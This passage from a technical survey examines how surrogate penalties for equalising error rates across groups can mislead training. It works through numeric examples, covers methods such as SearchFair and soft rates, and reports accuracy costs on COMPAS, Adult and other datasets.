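The surrogate is smallest at c = 200, but the scheme selects c = 100, where the total is lowest. This final check matters because average scores only roughly track error rates. It cannot help if no classifier on the grid has small true gaps.

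The check also measures the gaps on the data used to fit the classifiers, so it will tend to underestimate them. Bechavod and Ligett rely on theoretical guarantees that the gaps will be similar for new people if the training set is large enough. A developer with plenty of data could instead make the choice using a separate validation set. Bechavod and Ligett also acknowledge that they tried only some combinations of c₁, c₂ and q, and that others might do better.

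### Absolute and squared penalties near zero

The choice between the absolute value and the square determines whether training can close the surrogate gap completely. Let g be the signed gap, and suppose the ordinary loss is ½(g − 0.2)², so training without a penalty would settle at g = 0.2.

With an absolute penalty, training minimises ½(g − 0.2)² + λ|g|. While g is positive, the slope of this expression is g − 0.2 + λ, which is zero at g = 0.2 − λ. The gap therefore shrinks steadily as λ grows and reaches zero at λ = 0.2. It stays at zero for any larger λ, because increasing g from zero would reduce the loss at a rate of only 0.2 while increasing the penalty at a rate of λ.

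With a squared penalty, training minimises ½(g − 0.2)² + λg², where g is the gap. The slope, g − 0.2 + 2λg, is zero at g = 0.2/(1 + 2λ). This is positive for every λ, so the gap never closes completely.

| λ | Gap with absolute penalty | Gap with squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.182 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.167 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.143 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.018 |

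The slope of the squared penalty is 2λg, which shrinks as the gap closes, while the opposing slope of the loss stays close to its full size. Reducing the gap to 0.01 takes a weight of 9.5. The same difference separates the lasso from ridge regression in statistics. The lasso penalises the absolute values of parameters and can set some of them to exactly zero, while ridge regression penalises their squares and only shrinks them.

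For the Bechavod-Ligett penalties, g corresponds to θ·x̄. A large enough weight on the absolute-value penalty makes the average scores exactly equal. This gives the same result as a hard equality constraint, so raising the weight further changes nothing. The error rates may still differ.

The absolute penalty is harder for gradient descent to handle, because its slope jumps from −λ to λ at zero. If λ = 0.5 and each step moves g against the slope by 0.1 times the slope's value, g changes by 0.05 per step. Starting from 0.01, it goes to −0.04, then back to 0.01, and keeps alternating instead of settling at zero. Smaller steps reduce the swings. Bechavod and Ligett avoided the problem by using CVXPY, a software package for convex problems that can handle such jumps in slope directly.

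The Huber function is a compromise between the absolute and squared penalties. For a gap g, it equals ½g² when |g| is at most some cut-off δ and δ(|g| − ½δ) beyond it, so it is smooth at zero and grows linearly for large gaps. *A Fair Classifier Using Kernel Density Estimation* (Cho, Hwang and Suh, 2020) uses this function and sets δ to 1 in an experiment on synthetic data. Differences between probabilities never exceed 1, so with that setting the Huber function is always half the squared penalty.

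### Counting only the misclassified

An average score includes everyone with the relevant true label, including people the classifier gets right. A person whose true label is negative affects the Bechavod-Ligett penalty more with a score of −4 than with a score of 1, although only the score of 1 makes them a false positive. Zafar and colleagues include only the mistakes. For false positives, they assign each person a number g, which is minus the score if the person's true label is negative and their score is positive, and zero otherwise. The further a false positive's score is above the threshold, the more that person contributes. A second version does the same for false negatives.

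They then compute the covariance between g and the protected attribute z, coded 0 or 1:

(1/N) · Σ (z − z̄) · g

where N is the number of people, z̄ is the average of z, and the sum runs over everyone. If the groups have N₀ and N₁ members, this equals N₀N₁/N² times the average g in group 1 minus the average g in group 0. Zafar and colleagues limit its size by a constraint, but the same quantity could serve as a penalty.

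Because these averages include everyone in a group, not just the true negatives, they can differ between groups with equal FPRs if the base rates differ. For example, the alternative to the invented classifier has an FPR of 0.23 in both groups, so it wrongly flags 138 of the 1,000 people in group 0 and 92 of the 1,000 in group 1. If its false positives have an average score of 1, the average g is −0.138 in group 0 and −0.092 in group 1, and the covariance is 0.0115 despite the equal FPRs. A constraint of exactly zero would therefore rule out this classifier, even though Zafar and colleagues expect the covariance to be close to zero when the error rates are equal. Averaging over the true negatives alone would remove this distortion.

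Counting only mistakes also makes the problem non-convex. Each group's average excess over the threshold is a convex function of θ, but the difference between two convex functions is generally not convex. Zafar and colleagues use a heuristic from convex-concave programming that replaces the non-convex part with a linear approximation, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats from the new solution. This is usually fast, but it may not find the best classifier.

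### Smooth versions of the decision

Scores have no upper limit, but decisions are always 0 or 1, so a surrogate can stay closer to the true rate if it also stays between 0 and 1. The usual choice is the sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the threshold. Averaging σ(t) over the members of a group whose true label is negative gives the soft FPR. Logistic regression and most neural networks for yes-or-no decisions already use the sigmoid to convert scores into probabilities.

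Multiplying the score by a number α before applying the sigmoid makes the curve steeper and closer to a step. In *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020) instead propose tanh(c·max(0, t)), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, another S-shaped curve. Their function is exactly zero below the threshold and rises towards 1 above it, faster for larger values of c.

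Cho and colleagues take their surrogate from kernel density estimation, which estimates a smooth distribution from a sample. They place a small bell curve of width h over each person's predicted probability and calculate how much of its area lies above the decision threshold. Someone far above the threshold counts as almost 1, someone far below as almost 0, and someone exactly on it as 0.5. The average over the people in a group whose true label is negative estimates the group's FPR. Like a steep sigmoid, this method replaces each decision with an S-shaped function of the predicted probability, and h sets the steepness. Cho and colleagues nevertheless present it as computing the fairness measure directly, without a proxy.

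The table compares these surrogates on eight invented examples whose true label is negative. Group 0 has scores of −3, −1, −0.5 and 0.5, and group 1 has scores of −4, −1, 1 and 2. The threshold is zero, so the true FPRs are 0.25 and 0.50.

| Average of | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual decisions | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Scores (Bechavod and Ligett) | −1.00 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Excess over the threshold (as in Zafar and colleagues) | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
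| Sigmoid, σ(t) | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Steep sigmoid, σ(10t) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| tanh(c·max(0, t)) with c = 1 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| tanh(c·max(0, t)) with c = 3 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Kernel estimate with h = 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The second and third gaps are in units of score, so doubling every parameter would double them without changing any decision. The ordinary sigmoid understates the true gap here because it counts a score of −0.5 as 0.38 of a false positive and a score of 1 as only 0.73. The steep sigmoid and the kernel estimate come very close to the true rates.

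The steeper a surrogate is, the closer it comes to a step function, which has no useful gradient. The slope of the ordinary sigmoid is 0.25 at the threshold and 0.20 at a score of −1. For σ(10t), the slope is 2.5 at the threshold but less than 0.0005 at −1, so almost the entire gradient comes from people with scores very near zero. Padh and colleagues recommend small values of c because larger ones improve the approximation but worsen the gradient. Their function is also flat below the threshold, so people with negative scores contribute nothing to the gradient.

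Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, found instead that steeper surrogates, with larger values of α, improved their results without making training harder. However, they used hard constraints and a more elaborate optimisation method than gradient descent, so their finding may not apply to a penalty in ordinary training. They often got better results from a smoothed ramp than from the sigmoid. The ramp rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 around the threshold, with its two corners rounded off.

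A steeper φ also helps by pushing its values towards 0 or 1. If every φ(t) is within γ of 0 or 1, on the same side as the decision, each group's surrogate rate is within γ of its true rate, so the true gap can exceed the surrogate gap by at most 2γ. Khatti and colleagues state a tighter limit of γ for demographic parity, but this does not hold in general. If everyone in one group has a value of 0.9 and everyone in the other has 0.1, then γ is 0.1, the surrogate gap is 0.8 and the true gap is 1, a difference of 2γ.

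The width h in the kernel method involves the same trade-off. Cho and colleagues tested its effect on 10,000 draws from a normal distribution, where the true share above the threshold was 0.5. Their estimates were 0.506, 0.508 and 0.509 for widths of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. They conclude that a rough choice of h is good enough, but the test measured only the accuracy of the estimate, which hardly depends on h in a sample this large. A very small h would still leave most people with no influence on the gradient.

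None of these S-shaped surrogates gives a convex objective. This matters little for neural networks, whose ordinary loss is not convex either.

### Adding the penalty to a training program

Soft rates are popular partly because they are easy to add to existing software. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023) built *fairret*, a library of fairness penalties for PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks. PyTorch calculates gradients automatically, so the developer only has to write the penalty as a formula. *FairNN* (2020) trains a neural network on (1 − β) times the cross-entropy plus β times an equalised-odds term. This is equivalent to the usual objective with penalty weight λ = β/(1 − β), so β = 0.9 corresponds to λ = 9.

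Error rates are easier to penalise during training than some other fairness measures. A soft FPR is the sum of the predicted probabilities for people whose actual outcome is negative, divided by the number of those people. The classifier affects only the sum, because the data fixes the number. Northpointe's measure in the COMPAS dispute, the share of flagged people who reoffend, is harder to penalise because the classifier also determines how many people are flagged. In experiments by Buyl and colleagues, all the methods tested were far less effective at reducing gaps in that kind of measure than gaps in true positive rates.

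Buyl and colleagues' simpler penalties compare each group's rate with the overall rate, as a ratio. Dividing by the overall rate prevents a classifier from reducing the penalty just by lowering every group's rate in proportion. The penalties then combine the groups' deviations, using either a norm such as the sum or a smooth approximation of the largest deviation. They push all the predicted probabilities in a group up or down by the same amount. Buyl and colleagues also offer projection penalties, which measure the distance from the current predictions to the nearest set that satisfies the fairness condition. These distinguish between individuals within a group, but they require a search for the nearest fair predictions at every training step. Ten rounds of optimisation were enough to approximate those predictions reasonably well.

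Neural networks usually train on minibatches, small random samples of the data, and update their parameters after each one. The following pseudocode describes one such step with a penalty on soft rates:

```
inputs: a batch with features x, true labels y and groups a
        parameters θ, penalty weights λ1 and λ2
        step size η, minimum count m (at least 1)

p = model(x, θ)                  # predicted probabilities
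objective = average cross-entropy of p against y

for (label, weight) in [(0, λ1), (1, λ2)]:
    A = people in the batch with y = label and a = 0
    B = people in the batch with y = label and a = 1
    if A and B each contain at least m people:
        gap = average of p over A − average of p over B
        objective = objective + weight × |gap|    # or gap²
    # otherwise, add no penalty for this label

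θ = θ − η × (gradient of objective with respect to θ)
```

Suppose a batch has six people, four of whom have a negative true label. The two negatives in group 0 have predicted probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4, and the two in group 1 have 0.5 and 0.7. The soft FPRs are 0.3 and 0.6, so the gap is 0.3. The other two people have a positive true label, and both are in group 0. Because the batch has no positives from group 1, the program skips the FNR penalty.

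With λ₁ = 0.5, the penalty's slope with respect to each true negative's probability is −0.25 in group 0 and 0.25 in group 1. Multiplying by p(1 − p), the slope of the sigmoid, gives the slope with respect to the score. For the person with a probability of 0.2, the penalty's slope is −0.25 × 0.16 = −0.040 and the cross-entropy's is 0.2/6 = 0.033. The total is negative, so the step pushes this person's score up, away from the correct answer. For the person in group 1 with a probability of 0.5, the penalty's slope is 0.063 and the cross-entropy's is 0.083, so both push the score down.

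Without the check for missing people, the program would divide by zero when it averaged over an empty set, and the resulting invalid number would spread to every parameter. Batches that produce an empty set can be common. If true positives from group 1 make up 1% of the data, a random batch of 128 people has a 28% chance of containing none of them. In a batch of 512, the size Cho and colleagues used in their synthetic experiment, the chance is about 0.6%.

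If the program omits the FNR penalty in 28% of batches, the penalty's average weight is only 72% of the λ₂ that the developer chose. Developers can instead draw batches that always contain some people from each combination of group and label. They must then reweight the ordinary loss, or the classifier will learn from the wrong mix of people.

Small batches also distort the penalty even when they include people from both sets. Buyl and colleagues point out that the average penalty over minibatches is a biased estimate of the penalty over the full data. For a squared penalty, the expected square of the batch gap equals the square of the true soft gap plus s₀²/n₀ + s₁²/n₁, where s₀ and s₁ are the standard deviations of the predicted probabilities in the two sets and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people from each set in the batch. If both standard deviations are 0.25 and the batch has ten people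 from each set, the bias is 0.0125, as large as the penalty for a true gap of 0.11. With 100 people from each, it is 0.00125, equivalent to a gap of 0.035.

This extra amount depends on θ, so it affects training as well as measurement. Training can reduce it by making predictions more alike among people with the same group and label, even if the two groups already have equal rates. Larger batches weaken the effect. The original Bechavod-Ligett penalty avoids this effect because x̄ comes from the whole training set.

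## When does a low penalty hide a large difference?

A penalty on average scores can be zero while the groups' error rates are far apart. Here are eight people whose true label is negative, judged against a threshold of zero:

| | Scores | Average score | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | −1, −1, −1, +3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Group 1 | +1, +1, +1, −3 | 0 | 0.75 |

The average scores are equal, so the Bechavod-Ligett penalty is zero and does not push training to change the classifier. Yet the classifier wrongly flags one person in group 0 and three in group 1. In each group, one extreme score offsets three moderate ones in the average, but each person counts only once in the false positive rate.

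Counting only misclassified examples, as Zafar and colleagues do, does not help here. Group 0 has one false positive, 3 above the threshold, and group 1 has three, each 1 above it, so the average excess is 0.75 in both groups. An ordinary sigmoid gives averages of 0.44 and 0.56, but this gap of 0.12 is only about a quarter of the true gap in false positive rates, 0.50. Multiplying the scores by five before applying the sigmoid raises the measured gap to 0.49 but, as with any steeper surrogate, weakens the gradient away from the threshold.

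The penalty also ignores the intercept, so adding the same number to every score leaves the penalty at zero but alters the FPRs:

| Added to every score | FPR, group 0 | FPR, group 1 | True gap | Difference in average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| +2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| +4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Even which group has the higher FPR changes from row to row. In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) prove that two widely used linear surrogates ignore the intercept in this way. In their example of 600 simulated people, shifting the decision boundary sideways changes the true gap but not the surrogate gap.

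### Flexible models and the search for a better weight

Linear surrogates have the least effect on flexible models, whose decision boundaries can bend around small clusters of people. Suppose group 1 has 1,000 people whose true label is negative, and their scores average 0.5 more than those of people in group 0 with the same label. A flexible model can close this gap by lowering the scores of ten of the 1,000 by 50 points each. That changes at most ten decisions, so group 1's false positive rate falls by at most one percentage point.

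Lohaus and colleagues tested this on 1,000 training examples from the Adult dataset, using a kernel classifier, which scores people by their similarity to training examples. They varied the limit on the surrogate gap and the strength of the ordinary regulariser, and measured demographic parity. Tightening the limit reduced the true gap only when the regulariser was strong. When the regulariser was weak, and the model therefore flexible, tightening the limit had no effect on the true gap.

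Their remedy, SearchFair, keeps a convex surrogate but drops the absolute value. A signed penalty always pushes in the same direction, against the group that the unpenalised classifier favours, and it goes on pushing after the gap has closed. One group therefore has the advantage at λ = 0 and the other at some larger λ. Lohaus and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild technical conditions, the true gap changes continuously in between, so it must pass through zero. SearchFair looks for the crossing by repeated halving:

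1. Train one classifier at λ = 0 and another at λ = 1, and confirm that their true gaps have opposite signs.
2. Train a third at the midpoint and measure its true gap.
3. Keep the half of the interval whose ends still have opposite signs, and return to step 2.
4. After ten rounds, choose whichever of the two remaining classifiers has the smaller gap.

Lohaus and colleagues compared SearchFair with several other methods on six datasets, repeating each experiment ten times. One of these methods, by Donini and colleagues, forces the groups' true positives to have equal average scores in training, as a very large absolute Bechavod-Ligett penalty on the FNR would. The table gives some results on test data. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict from other listed attributes whether a person is smiling. Sex is the protected attribute.

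| Data and model | Method | Difference in average scores | FNR gap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, flexible | No constraint | 0.47 | 0.24 | 18% |
| | Equal average scores | 0.28 | 0.17 | 19% |
| | SearchFair | 0.09 | 0.05 | 20% |
| CelebA, linear | No constraint | 0.52 | 0.26 | 16% |
| | Equal average scores | 0.03 | 0.22 | 16% |
| | SearchFair | 0.38 | 0.01 | 17% |
| COMPAS, linear | No constraint | 0.55 | 0.24 | 34% |
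| | Equal average scores | 0.03 | 0.01 | 46% |
| | SearchFair | 0.02 | 0.01 | 45% |

The CelebA results show the eight-score problem in real data. The constraint removed almost all of the difference in average scores, but the FNR gap fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. SearchFair found a classifier with almost equal FNRs whose average scores were still far apart, so a heavy penalty on average scores would have ruled it out. These were linear models, so model flexibility cannot fully explain the problem.

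On the Adult dataset, the flexible model met the constraint in training but had a difference of 0.28 on new people, so it had overfitted the constraint. When the aim was demographic parity, a similar constraint cut the flexible model's surrogate gap from 0.52 to 0.02 but its true gap only from 0.21 to 0.20.

On COMPAS, both methods equalised the FNRs, but with an error of about 46%, which is what a classifier would get by giving every defendant the same label. SearchFair, whose guarantee covers the gap but not accuracy, did the same with a linear model on Adult.

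The guarantee also does not fully carry over from training data to new cases. On a dataset of crime in American communities, with 1,500 training examples, the flexible version of SearchFair had an FNR gap of 0.30 on the test set, no better than one of the linear constraints. SearchFair also adjusts one weight to close one gap, whereas equalised odds requires two gaps to close together. Lohaus and colleagues consider only demographic parity and equal opportunity.

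### Scores far from the threshold

Yao and colleagues call the difference between the true gap and the surrogate gap the "surrogate-fairness gap". For the eight scores, this gap is 0.50 with average scores, 0.38 with the ordinary sigmoid and 0.01 with the steep one. They attribute much of the problem to people whose scores lie unusually far from the threshold, because a surrogate with no upper limit weights them heavily.

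To see how common such people are, they trained logistic regression on Adult, COMPAS and Bank Marketing, which records whether each client took out a term deposit. They then compared surrogates by using each in a demographic parity penalty. They propose a sigmoid surrogate whose steepness the developer tunes.

| | Adult | COMPAS | Bank Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People far from the threshold | 7.6% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
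| True gap with no penalty | 0.182 | 0.281 | 0.192 |
| With average scores | 0.060 | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| With an ordinary sigmoid | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.021 |
| With a sigmoid of tuned steepness | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.014 |

Average scores did better here than the eight-score example might suggest, removing between two thirds and six sevenths of the gap. The sigmoids removed more of it on all three datasets and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with average scores. But on COMPAS and Bank Marketing, the differences among the surrogates were smaller than the standard deviation of the results for average scores. The tuned sigmoid also had an extra setting, which Yao and colleagues chose for its fairness on validation data.

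The results support bounded surrogates more clearly than they support the explanation that distant scores are the main problem. The sigmoids helped more on Bank Marketing, where such scores are rare, than on COMPAS. If the explanation were right, they should have helped least on Bank Marketing. All of these tests concern demographic parity, and Yao and colleagues extend their analysis to FPR and FNR only in theory.

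They also claim that if the sigmoid's values all lie within γ of 0 or 1, on the same side as the decision, the true gap is at most half the surrogate gap plus γ. This limit is even tighter than Khatti and colleagues', and the example that refutes theirs, with values of 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in the other, also refutes this one.

A second proposal, the "balanced surrogate", multiplies one group's average by a factor chosen to make the surrogate gap equal the true gap. Training resumes with the new factor, and the process repeats until the factor settles. On Adult this reduced the true gap for average scores from 0.060 to 0.053, but with an ordinary sigmoid the gap rose from 0.033 to 0.037. It would not help with the eight scores, since both averages are zero and stay zero whatever the factor.

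### When a poor measure still gives the right decisions

A surrogate can measure the gap badly and still lead training to the right classifier. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, work out when this happens for signed penalties. They compare two objectives with the same λ. One combines the true loss from wrong decisions with the true signed gap, and the other replaces both with surrogates. They ask whether the classifiers that minimise the two objectives make the same decisions, given unlimited data and no restrictions on how scores are assigned.

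For convex surrogates and demographic parity, the answer depends on three conditions, all concerning slopes at the threshold:

- Raising a score slightly must suit the true positives better than the true negatives, as measured by the loss.
- The loss and the fairness term must have the same scale. The difference between the loss's slopes for the two labels must equal the difference between the fairness term's slopes for the two groups.
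- For a person on the borderline under the true objective, the effects of the loss and the fairness term must cancel at the threshold. Otherwise the boundary ends up in the wrong place.

The second condition is new to fairness problems, while the other two adapt conditions for ordinary classification. Cross-entropy has slopes of −½ and ½ at the threshold, a difference of 1, and the usual average-score surrogate for demographic parity also has a difference of 1. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, has slopes of −1 and 1, a difference of 2, so combining it with the same surrogate would give the fairness term only half its intended weight. The conditions for equal opportunity are similar but also depend on the share of people whose true label is positive.

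Average scores combined with cross-entropy therefore pass the test, even though they can miss a gap of 0.50. Both results can hold because a signed penalty uses the surrogate only for direction, so nothing makes training stop where the average scores are equal. With an absolute penalty of large enough weight, training does stop there, and the error rates at that point may be far from equal.

Song and colleagues cover demographic parity and equal opportunity, but not equalised odds, which would need conditions for both error rates at once. Their theorem also excludes S-shaped surrogates, which are not convex. A linear classifier cannot always give each person the best score, so it may miss the right decisions even when all three conditions hold.

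### Weights that are too large

A signed penalty has its own danger because a large λ can leave the objective without a minimum. For example, suppose the aim is demographic parity, the loss is cross-entropy, and the penalty lowers group 1's average score. Group 1 makes up half of the population. Among people who share a particular set of features, 80% belong to group 1 and 10% are truly positive.

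Once these people's scores are very low, lowering them by another point adds about 0.10 to their average loss, because the loss rises only for those whose true label is positive. It also reduces the penalty by λ × (0.80 − 0.50), or 0.30λ. If λ is above one third, the penalty falls by more than the loss rises, however low the scores already are. Training can then improve the objective forever by driving the scores towards minus infinity.

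The most extreme kind of person in the data determines the largest workable penalty weight, λ, for everybody. If some people of this kind are almost certain to be negative, even a tiny λ is too large. In a simulation by Song and colleagues, the largest workable λ was 1.18. The classifier stayed close to the best possible value of the true objective when λ was below 1.18, but moved rapidly away from it when λ was higher.

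Absolute and squared penalties avoid this failure because they cannot fall below zero. An ordinary regulariser also stops the scores from growing without bound, but it can hide the problem because the software then returns a classifier whatever the weight. Song and colleagues used a small regulariser in their simulation, and the results above the limit were still poor.

Another test of the method used credit records of 150,000 people to predict who would fall seriously behind on payments within two years. The groups were borrowers under 25 and everyone else, and the classifier did not use age when making predictions. With a support vector machine, the gap in true positive rates fell from 0.127 without a penalty to 0.0015 at a penalty weight of λ = 0.9, while the misclassification cost hardly changed. At λ = 2, the penalty raised young borrowers' scores so much that the gap was 0.489. With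 logistic regression, the best weight was about 0.4, so a weight that suits one loss can be much too large for another.

The gap of 0.0015 is imprecise because borrowers under 25 made up only about 2% of those who fell behind, or roughly 217 people. With so few people, the group's true positive rate has a standard error of about 0.03, so the data are compatible with an actual gap of six percentage points in either direction.

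### What an exact penalty does to individual decisions

The penalty can still do harm if the true gap replaces the surrogate. *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* (Finocchiaro, 2023) studies how exact penalties change the best decision when the decision-maker already knows each person's chance of being positive. The simplest case has two people, one from each group.

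Her "FPR" is not the usual one. It is the share of flagged people whose true label is negative, more commonly called the false discovery rate (FDR), and is one minus the measure that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. The conclusion holds for either rate. Say that Ann, in group 0, has a 30% chance of being positive and Beth, in group 1, has a 55% chance. The table adds each gap to the expected share of wrong decisions, with λ = 0.2:

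| Decision | Expected error | FDR gap | Total with FDR | FPR gap | Total with FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear both | 0.425 | 0 | 0.425 | 0 | 0.425 |
| Flag Beth only | 0.375 | 0.45 | 0.465 | 1 | 0.575 |
| Flag Ann only | 0.625 | 0.70 | 0.765 | 1 | 0.825 |
| Flag both | 0.575 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.575 |

Without a penalty, the best choice is to flag Beth, who is more likely than not to be positive, and clear Ann. With either penalty, the best choice is to clear both. If Ann's chance of being positive were 80%, the best choice would be to flag both. The decision about Beth therefore depends on Ann's chance, even when Beth's own chance stays the same.

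Finocchiaro proves that adding a penalty to the loss leaves the best decisions unchanged in every possible population only if the penalty alone would favour the same decisions as the loss. Penalties on differences between groups do not meet this condition. Classifying everyone as negative always brings them to zero, so readers can learn little from a small gap, even a true one, unless accuracy is reported with it.

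A penalty may also have little effect in a particular population. On a German lending dataset, Finocchiaro found that the choice of λ made little difference to any of the gaps. She attributes this partly to the groups' average chances of a positive label, which were 73% for older applicants and 58% for those under 25. With these averages, the best decision for the average member of both groups was the same with or without a penalty.

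### Choosing by the true gap

Bechavod and Ligett's training scheme addresses much of the criticism of their surrogate. The scheme makes its final choice using the true gaps in error rates, so a penalty of zero would not favour a classifier like the one behind the eight scores. They also applied the method to logistic regression, whose boundary cannot curve around a few people to reduce the penalty.

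Lohaus and colleagues' own additional experiments support this defence. In their main comparison, they chose the regulariser and other settings for accuracy alone. When they instead discarded settings with less than 90% of the best accuracy and chose the fairest of the rest, the linear constraints did about as well as SearchFair on most datasets. They object that it is then unclear whether the constraint or the choice of settings produced the result. That matters for understanding the method, but much less for obtaining a fair classifier.

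Selection still failed for linear models on CelebA and for equal opportunity on Adult. It can only choose from the candidates that training produces. A finer grid of penalty weights would probably not have helped on CelebA, where the FNR gap was still 0.22 after the difference in average scores had almost disappeared.

A practitioner should therefore record the following for every penalty weight, using validation data and the threshold that will apply in practice:

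- The value of the penalty beside the true FPR and FNR gaps. If the penalty falls and the gaps do not, a larger weight is unlikely to help. A bounded surrogate, a simpler model or a signed penalty may.
- The sign of each gap. A gap that closes and then reopens in the other direction means that the weight is too large.
- The error of a classifier that gives everyone the same label. If the penalised classifier is no better, its equal error rates are worthless.
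- The spread of scores within each group and true label, since a few extreme values can dominate an average.

Any later change to the threshold or intercept calls for new measurements of both gaps, even if the penalty has not moved.

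## How much accuracy has it cost on tabular data?

Bechavod and Ligett first compared their penalty with other methods on the records of 5,278 Black and white defendants in ProPublica's COMPAS data. They trained logistic regression on five features (age, sex, race, number of prior offences and severity of the charge) to predict who would reoffend within two years. Each of their five random splits used 70% of the defendants for training and the rest for testing.

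The results for the three rival methods are copied from Zafar and colleagues. The methods are Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint, Hardt and colleagues' group thresholds, and a simple baseline that repeatedly retrains the classifier, each time giving more weight to its mistakes in the group with the higher error rate. The table shows the results when each method was set to equalise both error rates between groups.

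| Method | Accuracy | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic regression | 0.672 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Squared penalty | 0.661 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Absolute penalty | 0.654 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Covariance constraint | 0.661 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Heavier weights on one group's mistakes | 0.660 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Group thresholds | 0.645 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Same label for everyone | 0.530 | 0 | 0 |

The squared penalty removed about nine tenths of both gaps and reduced accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. The absolute penalty reduced accuracy by 1.8 points. The remaining gaps could be due to chance, since each test set had only about 250 white and 500 Black reoffenders. With samples of that size, two groups with the same true FNR would show an average gap of about 0.03. The equivalent FPR gap is about 0.02.

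The comparison with the rival methods is less reliable. According to Bechavod and Ligett, Zafar and colleagues chose their settings after seeing the test results, which makes the three rival methods look better than they should. Bechavod and Ligett chose theirs using only the training data. Zafar and colleagues also averaged signed differences, so chance errors in opposite directions partly cancel in their figures.

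Other differences also put the competing methods at a disadvantage. Zafar and colleagues trained on only half of the defendants and used no ordinary regulariser, and their plain logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.668. From that baseline, the covariance constraint lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points and the group thresholds lowered it by 2.3.

Bechavod and Ligett also ran the squared penalty with a half-and-half split, which gave an accuracy of 0.659 and gaps of 0.01 and 0.05. Adjusting this classifier's decisions afterwards brought both gaps to 0.01 at an accuracy of 0.655, one percentage point higher than using group thresholds on a plain classifier. That difference is about the standard error of accuracy on a single test set of that size, so it is weak evidence of an advantage at best.

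### Comparison with giving everyone the same label

A classifier that gives everyone the same label has no gap in error rates between groups, and its accuracy is the share of people in the larger class. Of the 5,278 defendants, 2,795 did not reoffend, so predicting that nobody will reoffend is right 53.0% of the time. Logistic regression without a penalty is 14.2 percentage points more accurate. Adding the squared penalty removed about 8% of that improvement, and adding the absolute penalty removed about 13%. Both losses are modest given how large the gaps they closed were.

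Bechavod and Ligett tested the penalty on three more datasets, this time training on 30% of the records because their solver was unstable on large training sets. The tasks were to predict whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 (the Adult dataset), whether a Taiwanese credit card client defaulted, and whether an American law student passed the bar exam. The protected attribute was sex in the first two datasets and race in the third.

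| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (30,162 people) | Plain | 0.800 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| | Squared penalty | 0.783 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| | Absolute penalty | 0.776 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| | Same label for everyone | 0.751 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit card default (30,000) | Plain | 0.807 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| | Squared penalty | 0.806 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| | Absolute penalty | 0.807 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
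| | Same label for everyone | 0.758 to 0.792 | 0 | 0 |
| Bar exam (20,839) | Plain | 0.951 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| | Squared penalty | 0.950 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Absolute penalty | 0.950 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| | Same label for everyone | pass rate not given | 0 | 0 |

Bechavod and Ligett report that accuracy fell most on Adult, where the plain classifier was also the most unfair. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) reports that 24.9% of the people in a sample of Adult with the same number of rows have a positive label, so a classifier can reach 75.1% accuracy by predicting a low income for everyone. Plain logistic regression was only 4.9 points better than that. The absolute penalty lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, half of what the classifier had gained from its features, and the squared penalty removed a third of that gain. The results on Adult therefore do not support Bechavod and Ligett's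 conclusion that fairness is often achievable "at nearly no cost to accuracy".

On the credit card data the penalty barely reduced accuracy, but it had little to correct because the plain classifier's gaps were already only 0.01 and 0.05. *Fair-Net* (2021) reports 3.14 non-defaulters for every defaulter among men and 3.81 among women, so a classifier that always predicted no default would be right for 75.8% of men and 79.2% of women. The penalised classifiers' overall accuracy was better than that by somewhere between 1.4 and 4.9 points.

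Of the four datasets, only COMPAS provides good evidence that the penalty can close a large gap with little loss of accuracy. The bar exam result looks like the best of the four, with an FPR gap of 0.16 closed and accuracy lowered by a tenth of a point. But if 95% of the students passed, a classifier could achieve the same result by predicting that everyone would pass. Bechavod and Ligett do not report the pass rate, so we cannot rule this out from their figures.

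### How much depends on the data and the model

The loss in accuracy also depends on how good the plain classifier was. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) benchmarked methods applied during training, running 45,079 experiments with the same data preparation. They first trained models without a fairness term, ten times each with different data splits and random seeds. The table shows some of their results in percentages, next to the accuracy of giving everyone the same label, calculated from the class ratios they report.

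| Dataset | Attribute | Same label for everyone | Plain model | FNR gap | Suitable for testing fairness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
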